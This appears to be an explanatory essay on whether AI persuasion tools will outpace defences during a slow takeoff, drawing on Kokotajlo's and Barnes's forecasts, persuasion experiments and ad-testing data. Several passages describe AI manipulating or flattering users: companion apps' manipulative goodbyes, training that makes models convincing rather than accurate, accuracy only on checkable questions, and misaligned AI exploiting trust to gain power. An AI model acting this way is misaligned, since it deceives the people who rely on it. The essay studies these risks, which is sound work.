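# Will AI persuasion tools outpace defences during a slow takeoff, and what would that do to collective epistemics?

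## What does the question compare, and who first asked it?

Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) give people better tools for persuading one another and for checking what they hear. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have argued since 2020 about which kind of tool will improve faster while AI advances over several years. They also disagree about whether the balance between them will shift gradually or sharply, and how much a large shift would damage a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it.

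AI persuasion tools and defences against them were both in use in the United States before the midterm elections of November 2026. In West Virginia, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives, used a chatbot to text with voters. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that his campaign sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 recipients, roughly 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. The campaign received every conversation, along with a summary and a score for how much the voter agreed with Parsi. Firms that sell such chatbots let campaigns choose whether the software mainly informs voters or tries to persuade them.

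Elsewhere in the state, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He is one of several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), some of whom use chatbots to verify or debunk viral claims. Researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven popular chatbots that October. They found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers, and errors that could mislead a voter in 5.9% of the answers about how and when to vote, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude did badly, objected that part of the testing may have bypassed its safeguards, but the nonprofit said its own comparison showed similar results either way. Chatbots can also flatter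 voters. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that pushes a voter further in the direction he already leaned. ChatGPT could therefore persuade Johnson even if no campaign were using it to do so.

### The terms of the comparison

A persuasion tool is any system that helps someone change what others believe, value or do. Examples include Parsi's texting software, a program that tests slogans, a social media feed and an app that coaches human canvassers. The term covers persuasion towards true beliefs as well as false ones, so a chatbot that talks people out of a false rumour is also a persuasion tool. A defence is anything that makes people or institutions harder to mislead, such as ordinary scepticism, fact-checking, warning labels, platform rules and AI systems that check claims. A good defence should not make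 people resist all persuasion, because someone who rejects every argument is as hard to inform as to mislead.

The offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war, here means how well the available persuasion tools work against the available defences when both sides put in comparable effort. Stronger tools do not shift the balance if defences improve enough to offset them. Suppose that a persuasive message moves an undefended audience by 5 points on some scale of opinion, and that the usual defences remove a fifth of the effect, leaving 4 points. Ten years later, the best message moves an undefended audience by 10 points, but defences now remove three fifths of the effect, which again leaves 4 points.

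Collective epistemics is how well a society or community forms true beliefs, corrects its errors and uses what it knows to make decisions. It depends on more than the balance between persuasion tools and defences, because a society could benefit from effective persuasion if its most effective persuaders are mostly right.

### Why the length of the transition matters

"Takeoff" usually means AI's passage from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), gave a testable definition of a slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling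 in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting a period of years in which AI had already transformed the economy but had not yet reached its full power.

History mostly fits that pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable earlier one around the beginning of agriculture, for which records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution fit the pattern.

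"Slow takeoff" has more than one meaning. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Christiano's definition is about smoothness, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner than an abrupt one. For persuasion, what matters is that the transition to very powerful AI takes years and visibly changes the world before it is complete.

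If the transition took days or weeks, nobody would have time to build new persuasion tools, sell them and change many minds before far more powerful systems made the matter irrelevant. A transition over several years would leave time for that, and also for governments, companies and voters to notice the dangers of AI and respond. How well they respond depends on the same collective epistemics that persuasion tools might be weakening. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objected to dating takeoff by economic output because people might lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk before growth accelerates at all. He listed a massive deterioration of collective epistemics through persuasion tools as one way this could happen.

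### Kokotajlo's forecast

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, had already imagined software that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any target audience. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, started from that remark and asked how likely such tools were to improve relative to countermeasures. He labelled the post speculation and published it on the online forum LessWrong in November 2020, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

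He described six kinds of tool, including analysers, feeders, chatbots and coaches. Analysers use focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two or more versions of a message on real people) to craft and aim propaganda. Feeders choose what people see, as news feeds and search engines do. Chatbots talk to the target directly. He imagined that companies would build them to hold users' attention, and that someone could then retrain them to persuade. Coaches read the user's conversation with the target, along with whatever else the user knows about the target, and advise the user on what to say next.

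Drugs and the "Imperius Curse" are more exotic. A drug might make someone more suggestible when a coached persuader makes a request. The Imperius Curse, named after a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter novels, is an input that makes its target agree to a request or adopt a belief. Kokotajlo presumed it would fail on humans but thought it might work on AI systems, because an attacker who stole a copy of one could try inputs on it until one worked.

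Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools and defences to improve gradually, with the balance shifting somewhat towards the tools and causing "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He did not rule out more extreme outcomes, especially in a slow takeoff. He also gave 5% credence to the idea that the problem matters more than AI alignment, though he added that it probably doesn't. That figure concerns the relative importance of the two problems; he gave no probability for a collapse of public reasoning. He later withdrew the post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", as a mistake because most of what he had described was people using tools on other people.

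Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, wrote a long report on the subject in 2021, drawing heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. In her strongest example of persuasion, a person who knows that an AI system may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and has an even chance of coming away trusting it above their other sources for the next few days. In a more moderate example, an AI companion sways its user, after some months, about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. Barnes estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment failures, with some overlap between the two. Kokotajlo agreed with most of the report but thought it neglected more mundane possibilities, such as much cheaper censorship and propaganda twice as effective as before, which he considered dangerous enough.

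### How researchers measure persuasion

Neither author had much experimental evidence on AI persuasion to work with. Researchers have since produced a good deal, most of it with one basic design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then talked with a language model under instructions to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

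effect = average final score with persuasion − average final score without it

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. The control group shows what would have happened anyway, such as people changing their answers just because they were asked twice. Using each person's score from before the conversation lets researchers estimate the effect more precisely.

Suppose average agreement with a statement ends at 50 in the control group and 55 in the persuaded group, an effect of 5 percentage points. Immediately after the conversation, people who had it agree with the statement 5 points more, on average, than they otherwise would have. This does not mean that 5% of them changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, or a tenth of them may have moved by 50 points and the rest not at all. The average also does not show how many people changed sides. That depends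 on how many began near the middle, because someone who goes from 20 to 25 is still opposed.

Experiments on real elections give both kinds of figure. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris on policy moved Donald Trump's supporters by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale of support, according to CBS News. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about 1 in 25 American participants in the same study went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, as did roughly 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland.

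Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. At that rate, a 5-point shift shrinks to about 2 points, which is still a lasting change from a conversation of a few minutes.

An attitude score is a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions. In one, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. (This is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with points on an attitude scale.) In the other, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed attitudes and how many signatures it won.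 An experiment that ranks tools by their effect on attitudes may therefore rank them wrongly for someone who wants votes or donations. Participants in both experiments were also paid for their attention, which a campaign has to win for itself.

### Capability, use and public effect

People arguing about AI persuasion often conflate what the tools can do, how widely they are used, and what happens to public belief. These may change over time in different ways.

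Capability is how well a tool persuades people who are already listening. Experiments measure it well, and it is already high. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Use is harder to establish, and nobody seems to know how many American campaigns text voters with generative AI. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) does have figures from two firms that sell the service. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 was about halfway to a target of more than 100. Vector Political had sent two and a half million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

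Public effect is what remains across a whole population after most people have ignored the message, some of the persuasion has worn off and the other side has replied. Parsi's campaign illustrates how far this can fall short of capability. If each of his 400 conversations had moved a voter by 5 points, the average shift among all 23,000 recipients would have been less than a tenth of a point. This rough calculation leaves out anything those voters went on to tell their friends, but it shows how a tool that is strong in the laboratory can have little effect on an electorate. Capability and public effect can also differ for other reasons. A mediocre chatbot can have a large effect if a popular app puts it in front of everyone, and two rival campaigns with excellent chatbots may largely cancel each other out.

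Defences have the same three curves. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in October 2026 for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), and found that 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Of that group, 71% were using them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. So however accurate AI fact-checkers had become by then, only about 6% of adults were using a chatbot to check what they heard or read about the elections.

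## Why might persuasion tools improve faster than defences, and why might they not?

People who worry about AI persuasion mostly give reasons to expect better persuasion tools. To forecast that these tools will improve faster than defences, we also need a reason to think persuaders have some advantage over defenders, such as cheaper training data, quicker learning or more money.

### Short tasks and plentiful feedback

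Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that persuasion suits machine learning because it needs little foresight and produces a lot of feedback. She asked whether highly persuasive AI could arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over months, as a chief executive does. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, so learning to win one is much easier than learning to act in the world over months or years, even if the developer rewards the model for what its target believes several days later. Developers can also start by having the model imitate skilled human persuaders, and can treat the target's tone as an early sign of success.

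Barnes estimated that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to talk with a model and report their opinions afterwards. This would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. A canvasser holding 20 such conversations a day, 250 days a year, would need 6,000 years to have as many. Training after each conversation would make the model slightly more likely to repeat whatever had worked. She guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group loyalty, which a model could learn without having to construct a long and consistent argument.

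The trouble lies in what the paid participants report. Barnes conceded that an opinion collected straight after the conversation is "not an ideal reward signal", because it is short-term and people do not always believe what they say they believe. A developer who wants lasting change has to wait and ask again, by which time there is less to detect. Take an ordinary test of two tactics, one of which moves people 1 point further than the other on a 100-point scale. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each tactic:

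16 × 20² / 1² = 6,400

Suppose that two fifths of the difference survives a month, roughly the retention that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The number needed for each tactic is then:

16 × 20² / 0.4² = 40,000

At Barnes's rates, all the test's conversations would cost about $43,000 in the first case and $267,000 in the second, not counting payments for follow-up survey responses.

Most models get hardly any practice at persuading people. They train on human writing and preferences, which may teach a model to predict what someone will say without teaching it how to change that person's mind. A developer could let models practise on each other, but tactics that fool a model may not work on a human. Skill may also stop helping much beyond a fairly low level. Unlike chess, where fixed rules and a clear result let the better player keep winning, persuasion depends on moods, events and luck.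 Beyond a modest level of skill, salespeople seem to succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. If that is right, AI would gain more from holding millions of conversations than from being exceptionally persuasive in each one.

These difficulties may slow persuasion tools down less than they seem to. General progress in AI can make a model more persuasive without any practice on people. For example, the systems that out-persuaded champion debaters in 2026 owed much of their advantage to supplying more information, faster. Barnes also pointed out that a persuader need not change a mind permanently in one sitting if it becomes the source its target trusts most and sees the target again before the effect wears off. An app that people talk to every day would meet the second condition, and would also collect repeated readings of their opinions at little extra cost.

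However, Barnes was comparing persuasion with strategic planning, not with defence. Rebutting a false rumour is also a short task, and a fact-checker can ask people whether they still believe the rumour as easily as a propagandist can. The feedback argument is a good reason to expect persuasion tools to improve early in a slow takeoff, but no reason to expect defences to fall behind.

### Learning from whole populations

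Kokotajlo argued that people have strengthened their defences partly by learning to recognise old tricks, but that the propagandists they faced also learned slowly, because their evidence was delayed and noisy. An AI tool, by contrast, can learn constantly from everyone it reaches.

Persuasion tools could use strategies that work only after being refined on a particular kind of target. Kokotajlo imagined a tool that builds support for machine rights. It prompts people to consider and reject the simulation argument (that we may be living in a computer simulation), then challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. In his invented figures, 90% of one demographic group become flustered. If the tool then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of the targets go along with an argument for machine rights the following week, compared with 10% normally.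 A human persuader could hardly discover this sequence, because doing so would require trying many variations on thousands of similar people.

Persuaders also get better feedback than their targets do. A campaign can measure whether a message worked, but a voter it misled usually doesn't find out, and so can't learn from the mistake.

Defenders can also pool their experience. When one person marks an email as spam, the provider can block similar messages for millions of others. AI could extend this kind of filtering to persuasion. Suppose an attacker's model drafts 1,000 messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead the target most. If the target has an equally good model that reads his messages first, it can make the same prediction and warn him. The attacker then gains little from AI, because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one.

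This works less well on messages that contain nothing false. Each of the 1,000 drafts might be something an honest friend would say. The defender sees only the one that arrives, and can't easily tell a chance remark from one the attacker picked for its effect. Over a long correspondence, the defender might notice that the errors all lean the same way, but it may still have trouble deciding what counts as manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, notes that there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, as when someone supports a case with a selection of true facts.

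Kokotajlo's argument implies that persuasion tools will improve faster than defences as long as the tools share lessons across millions of conversations while most targets learn alone. That advantage would shrink or disappear if most people also used software that shared lessons.

### Training a model to convince and training it to be right

A developer can train a model to persuade by asking ordinary raters whether it persuaded them, but training it to explain things correctly requires experts to check its explanations. Barnes thought training for persuasion was much easier to do on a large scale.

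Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A developer asks a model how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, and the model writes two answers. The first is 95%, on the grounds that the test is wrong only 5% of the time. The second is about 2%. Of every 1,000 people tested, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

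A rater who knows no statistics may well choose the first answer, which is short and agrees with common sense. Training then makes such answers more likely. Asking the rater which answer is correct, instead of which is more convincing, would not help, because he can only go by what convinces him. A statistician would choose the second answer, but her verdict costs more. If she charges $200 an hour and takes 15 minutes, it costs $50, compared with $1 for a rater who earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes.

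Ordinary raters often prefer the right answer, since the truth is usually easier to defend. But where their intuition misleads them, the training that makes a model more convincing also makes it less accurate. This can happen without anyone intending it. Barnes warned that developers who train on simple customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing misconceptions.

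In many fields, though, answers are easy to check. Developers can run tests on a program, verify a formal proof with software, and compare a forecast with the weather that follows. They can train models on such questions and hope that the models will also be accurate on others. They could also penalise a model whenever raters approve an answer that the developer knows to be wrong, so that it becomes worse at making false claims convincing. But the model might learn to recognise the questions with known answers and be accurate only on those.

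Philosophy may be the hardest case. A commenter on Barnes's post observed that raters can say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them as easily as in any other field, but that we have little idea what makes such an argument correct. Using professional philosophers as raters would only train the model to persuade philosophers. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and which ways of doing it lead to the truth. In an exchange about how to build a good future, Dai said that this would take a breakthrough so convincing that everyone agrees with it. But if an AI system had produced that agreement, it would be poor evidence of a breakthrough, because an argument can persuade people without being right.

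Metaphilosophy matters more in disputes about values, such as what people owe to animals or future generations, than in factual questions such as how a senator voted, which can be settled without it. Political persuasion is often about values as well as facts, so if AI's philosophical competence lagged behind its other abilities, some of the most important arguments would be the least protected. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discuss whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI must lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

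Of the arguments for a shift towards offence, this one bears most directly on relative speed. According to it, training a model for persuasion costs less than training the same model for defence. The difference should be small where claims are easy to check and large where even experts disagree.

### Who pays for persuasion and who pays for accuracy

The companies that run popular chatbots can use their conversation data to make people easier or harder to mislead, and which they do depends partly on who pays. Barnes expected persuasion tools to be well funded. She put annual spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars and on propaganda at tens of billions, though she had found no reliable estimate for propaganda. The entertainment industry would pay for lifelike, attractive characters even if nobody wanted to use them for persuasion. But she also noted that rich industries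 don't always produce good AI research. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was developed by the AI company DeepMind, although the pharmaceutical industry is very large and had strong reasons to want such a system.

Some companies already profit from manipulating their users. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors, in which many companion apps used emotionally manipulative tactics to prolong the conversation when users said goodbye. Users stayed longer and wrote more, and their activity after saying goodbye sometimes rose as much as 14-fold. Longer conversations provide the time and attachment that a persuader would need, though keeping people talking is not the same as changing their beliefs. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues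 that AI tools will influence how people learn, plan their days and even write laws, so their owners' incentives will matter in many more areas of life than those of social media companies did.

Accuracy can also be profitable. A hospital or an engineering firm can lose heavily by acting on a wrong answer, and will pay to avoid one. But customers reward accuracy most reliably when they can recognise it. They soon learn whether advice on the quickest way home was good, but may never find out whether they got the right answer about which party's tax plan would raise wages.

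An AI assistant could win a user's trust on questions he can't check by answering well on questions he can. In one of Barnes's examples, an assistant generally sounds wise and is highly competent in everyday matters where its user knows the truth. Barnes gives even odds that he comes to think it more reliable than his human friends on questions where he doesn't know the answer, and lets it summarise his news. An honest company could make such an assistant an excellent defence, because the user would check rumours with a source that is usually right. But a company that wanted to influence him could exploit the same trust.

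The incentive argument supports a conclusion about relative speed only if we can compare the money spent on persuasion tools with the money spent on defences. Barnes's figures cover only persuasion, and much advertising money buys space in front of an audience, which does little to improve the tools. Her figures do show that persuasion tools are unlikely to stall for lack of funds.

### Evolved scepticism and the trusted assistant

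People have tried to manipulate each other for about as long as they have been able to talk. Barnes thought natural selection had probably favoured people who were good at manipulating others and hard to manipulate themselves. If so, a stranger should find few easy ways to change what someone does.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues had made a general case of this kind in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Communication could stay worthwhile only if listeners could filter what they hear, such as by judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, or whether a claim fits with what they already know. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, applied the idea to propaganda, advertising and religion in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), and argued that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Kokotajlo listed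 the book among things he would read if he took the subject further.

The evidence Barnes cited mostly fits. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. In the studies of propaganda and misinformation she looked at, the measurable effects were small, such as 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share, but the exposure was often small too, perhaps a few minutes of television a week. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, though Barnes had the impression that the agency did not run it especially well.

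All this supports her conclusion that short conversations with people we don't trust are unlikely to change our important actions. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that someone has used every day for a year. *Epistemic Vigilance* describes how people judge a source partly by its competence and goodwill, and a good assistant would do well on both. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. People would have excellent reasons to trust a powerful AI system, and the question would be whether they noticed when it told them something wrong.

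Democracies have survived biased advice from human experts, who often exaggerate threats in their own field or let their political views affect their advice. This is some reassurance, but the politicians they advised still did much of the thinking themselves and could ask someone who disagreed. A person who hands most of his thinking to a single AI assistant gives up both protections, and if millions of people use the same assistant, they may all make the same mistake.

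Barnes also noted that some people with brain damage or neurological conditions become certain that impostors have replaced their family, whatever the evidence. Giving someone a particular false belief this strong seems much harder, but she wondered whether people's sense of whom to trust might be easier to disturb, and whether this was part of how cults work.

The evolutionary argument is about how strong people's defences are at the start, and is little help in predicting how fast either side will improve. Inherited caution changes over many generations, so if persuasion tools improve every year, people will have to keep up through learned habits, institutions and software.

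### Printing, radio and the internet

Kokotajlo noted that weapons and armour have each had the upper hand at different times. He thought persuasion tools had arguably gained ground in a similar way with the printing press, with radio, and again with the internet and large-scale data. Some people have suggested that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. The internet also brought search engines, Wikipedia and online forums, which help people find things out, but he thought collective epistemics had still deteriorated over the previous decade or so.

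The same inventions can support the opposite conclusion. Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, and the first scientific journals appeared in 1665. If printing is blamed for the war, it should probably get some credit for the journals, though both came more than 150 years later and other events could have contributed. Barnes had the impression that most past fears of epistemic decline were mistaken. She noted that people have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm, and that social media probably doesn't increase polarisation. The past may also look more sensible than it was, because good books are more likely to survive than the nonsense printed alongside them.

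Both sides rely on impressions. In a comment on Barnes's post, Kokotajlo said he would love to see research tracking the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over history. Without such data, we can see from the examples that the balance can shift, but not how often it has moved towards offence or by how much.

History may be a better guide to how long people need to adapt. Discussing his own post, Kokotajlo suggested that ideas suited to a new technology take time to appear and spread. If technology speeds up and this process doesn't, conditions will eventually change faster than people can adjust. He admitted that he didn't know the mathematics behind such claims. But even in a slow takeoff, a society that had generations to get used to printing might have only a few years to get used to AI persuasion. Unlike the printing press, AI could shorten the adjustment by helping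 people build defences, though people would still have to adopt them in time.

### How Barnes weighed the threat

Barnes turned her reasons for and against into rough odds, which she called "very made-up numbers". She asked whether a $100 million effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce persuasive systems at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning. She gave a 15% chance to the strongest kind, which can win the trust of someone who knows it may be lying. She gave 30% each to a companion with the influence of a charismatic partner and to the trusted assistant. The three possibilities overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. The estimates cover only whether the technology will be possible, not whether anyone will build it or how well defences will cope.

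When she estimated that the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure, she was counting persuasion as a separate problem. She also offered a different breakdown, in which society-wide persuasion plays a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failure, and some form of deception in almost all of them. She ranked the separate problem lower partly because it might not stay separate for long. Once AI can make superhuman strategic plans, manipulation becomes one of many ways for it to gain power.

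Barnes also suspected that she had focused too much on which kind of AI would come first. She wrote that the bigger danger might arise if developers solved alignment in a narrow sense while people still lacked the philosophical competence to stop persuasion from distorting how they reflect on their values. Weak defences would then still be a problem after the transition to powerful AI.

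## What do A/B testing and engagement optimisation show?

Highly persuasive AI was still a forecast when Kokotajlo and Barnes wrote, but advertisers, political campaigns and social media companies had already spent years testing messages on real people and improving them. Advertisers and campaigns mostly used A/B tests. Social media companies also used engagement optimisation, choosing content or training systems to produce it so as to maximise clicks, time spent, replies or approval. The size and speed of the gains from these methods give some indication of how much AI persuasion tools might gain from the same kind of feedback.

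### Choosing the best of many versions

An A/B test only helps someone find the best of the message versions they already have, so the gain depends on how much those versions differ in their effect. If ten ads all move viewers by 1 point, a campaign that tests them will end up with an ad that moves viewers by 1 point. The test will produce a winner anyway, because chance makes some ads look better than others.

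Suppose instead that the ads' true effects average 1 point on a 100-point scale of support, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The campaign shows each ad to 625 people, whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The chance error in each ad's average then has a standard deviation of:

30 / √625 = 1.2 points

(Error in the control group's average is the same for every ad, so it doesn't affect which one wins.) The measured effects vary both because the ads differ and because of chance, with a combined standard deviation of:

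√(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 points

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's measured effect will therefore be about:

1 + 1.54 × 1.3 = 3.0 points

Most of that lead is luck. True differences between the ads account for only 0.5² / 1.3², or about 15%, of the variation in the scores, so the winner's expected true effect is:

1 + 0.15 × 2.0 = 1.3 points

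The campaign has gained 0.3 points by testing, though its own results suggest a gain of 2. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. The same calculation shows what happens when the campaign tests more ads or more people:

| Ads tested | People who see each ad | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 625 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 625 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
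| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Language models can write the extra 90 ads for almost nothing, but testing them on people still costs money. Even a campaign that could measure every ad perfectly would reach only 2.6 points by choosing the best of 1,000. If its ads varied twice as much, it could reach 2.5 points by choosing the best of ten. An AI tool would therefore help a campaign more by writing ads that differ widely in quality than by writing many similar ones.

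### How much do political ads differ?

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential election on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, a new national sample saw one or two of that week's most prominent ads or, as a control, a car insurance ad, making 59 experiments in total. On average, an ad moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved stated voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded by similar amounts.

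The effects varied from ad to ad by no more than chance would produce. Yet anyone who looked only at the statistically significant results would have seen a few large effects and could easily have invented a theory to explain them. One ad appeared to backfire by nearly half a point on the five-point scale, while another appeared to help by 0.43 points (as corrected in the later *Errata*).

The ads may still have differed in ways that the experiments were too small to detect. Each week's 1,000 or 2,000 participants were split between several groups, so each group was far too small to reveal a difference of a fraction of a point. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used much more data. It analysed every relevant experiment that Swayable, an ad-testing company, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, a total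 of 146 experiments on 617 video ads with over 500,000 participants. The main outcome was how likely people said they were to vote for a candidate straight after watching the ad, converted to a 0 to 100 scale.

The average ad moved this score by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The last figure is close to what Coppock and colleagues found in 2016. With so many participants, Hewitt and colleagues could separate true differences between ads from chance. They estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 1.4 points in 2018 (a figure corrected in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*), and at 0.5 and 0.3 points in the 2020 races. An ad one standard deviation better than average is therefore roughly 50% more effective, though the absolute difference is tiny.

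Campaigns can rarely tell in advance which ads these will be. The researchers had assistants rate each ad for features such as anger, enthusiasm, new facts and the identity of the speaker. A feature predicted success consistently across elections in only one of 39 cases. In that case, pushier ads did better in both 2020 datasets at making people like a candidate, but not at winning their votes. So a campaign has to keep testing, because what worked last time may not work now. An AI tool that learned from past elections could have the same problem, which would weaken Kokotajlo's argument that such tools accumulate lessons faster than their targets do. But the tool might detect patterns in the ads that human raters missed.

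Hewitt and colleagues used their results to simulate Senate campaigns that could win one vote for every $200 of advertising without testing. Each ad cost $15,000 to make and $2.50 per participant to test. The campaigns did best by spending 10% to 13% of their media budget on making and testing ads. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would have won without it. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to 25,000. Richer campaigns gain more from testing because they can afford better tests and show the winning ad to more people.

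All this assumes that an ad that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on television, which nobody has properly tested. The effects are much smaller outside the survey. For the less prominent races of 2020, the researchers calculated that the average effect fell from about 1.5 points in the survey to 0.015 points in the field. Kalla and Broockman also examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat.

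Testing has nevertheless become common. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. The company claims in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. So a method that makes ads perhaps 50% more effective, at a modest cost, has taken most of a decade to become routine.

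### Headlines, websites and clicks

People who test headlines have found more dependable rules, but for winning clicks. Upworthy, a website known for its emotional headlines, tested different headlines and images for its articles. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues released an archive of 32,487 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues used the archive to test whether negative words attract readers. They analysed about 105,000 versions of news stories, which people saw 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Since people clicked about 1.5% of the time, that is an increase of a few hundredths of a percentage point. Detecting an effect this small takes an enormous amount of data, and click rates don't measure whether readers believed the stories.

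Most changes to websites also achieve little. Hewitt and colleagues cite Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte's study of 4,964 experiments on website design. The average effect was almost zero, at −0.001 standard deviations of the outcome. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.043, which is about 2 percentage points for an action that half of visitors take.

In some products, however, a few ideas account for most of the progress. Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues studied 1,450 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found that the best 2% of ideas produced about three quarters of the total gain. When gains are this concentrated, testing many ideas helps more than in the calculation for political ads above, and progress comes in occasional jumps. Political ads don't seem to work like this. Coppock and colleagues concluded that their measurements ruled out large effects. But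 they tested professionally made television ads, and a different kind of persuasion tool might not have the same limit.

### Meta's trial of a model trained on clicks

Meta has used the results of such tests to train a language model. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took ads for which advertisers had tried several texts while keeping everything else the same, and used them to train a second model to predict which of two texts would attract more clicks. Then they had the language model write ads, scored them with the second model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. They also penalised text that was very long or too different from what the model wrote before. The finished model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of a human-written ad, and the advertiser chooses which to use.

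From February to April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that had only learned to imitate good examples. The share of ad views that led to a click was about 3.1% with the older model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative increase of 6.7%. This evidence is fairly weak, because the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the relative increase.

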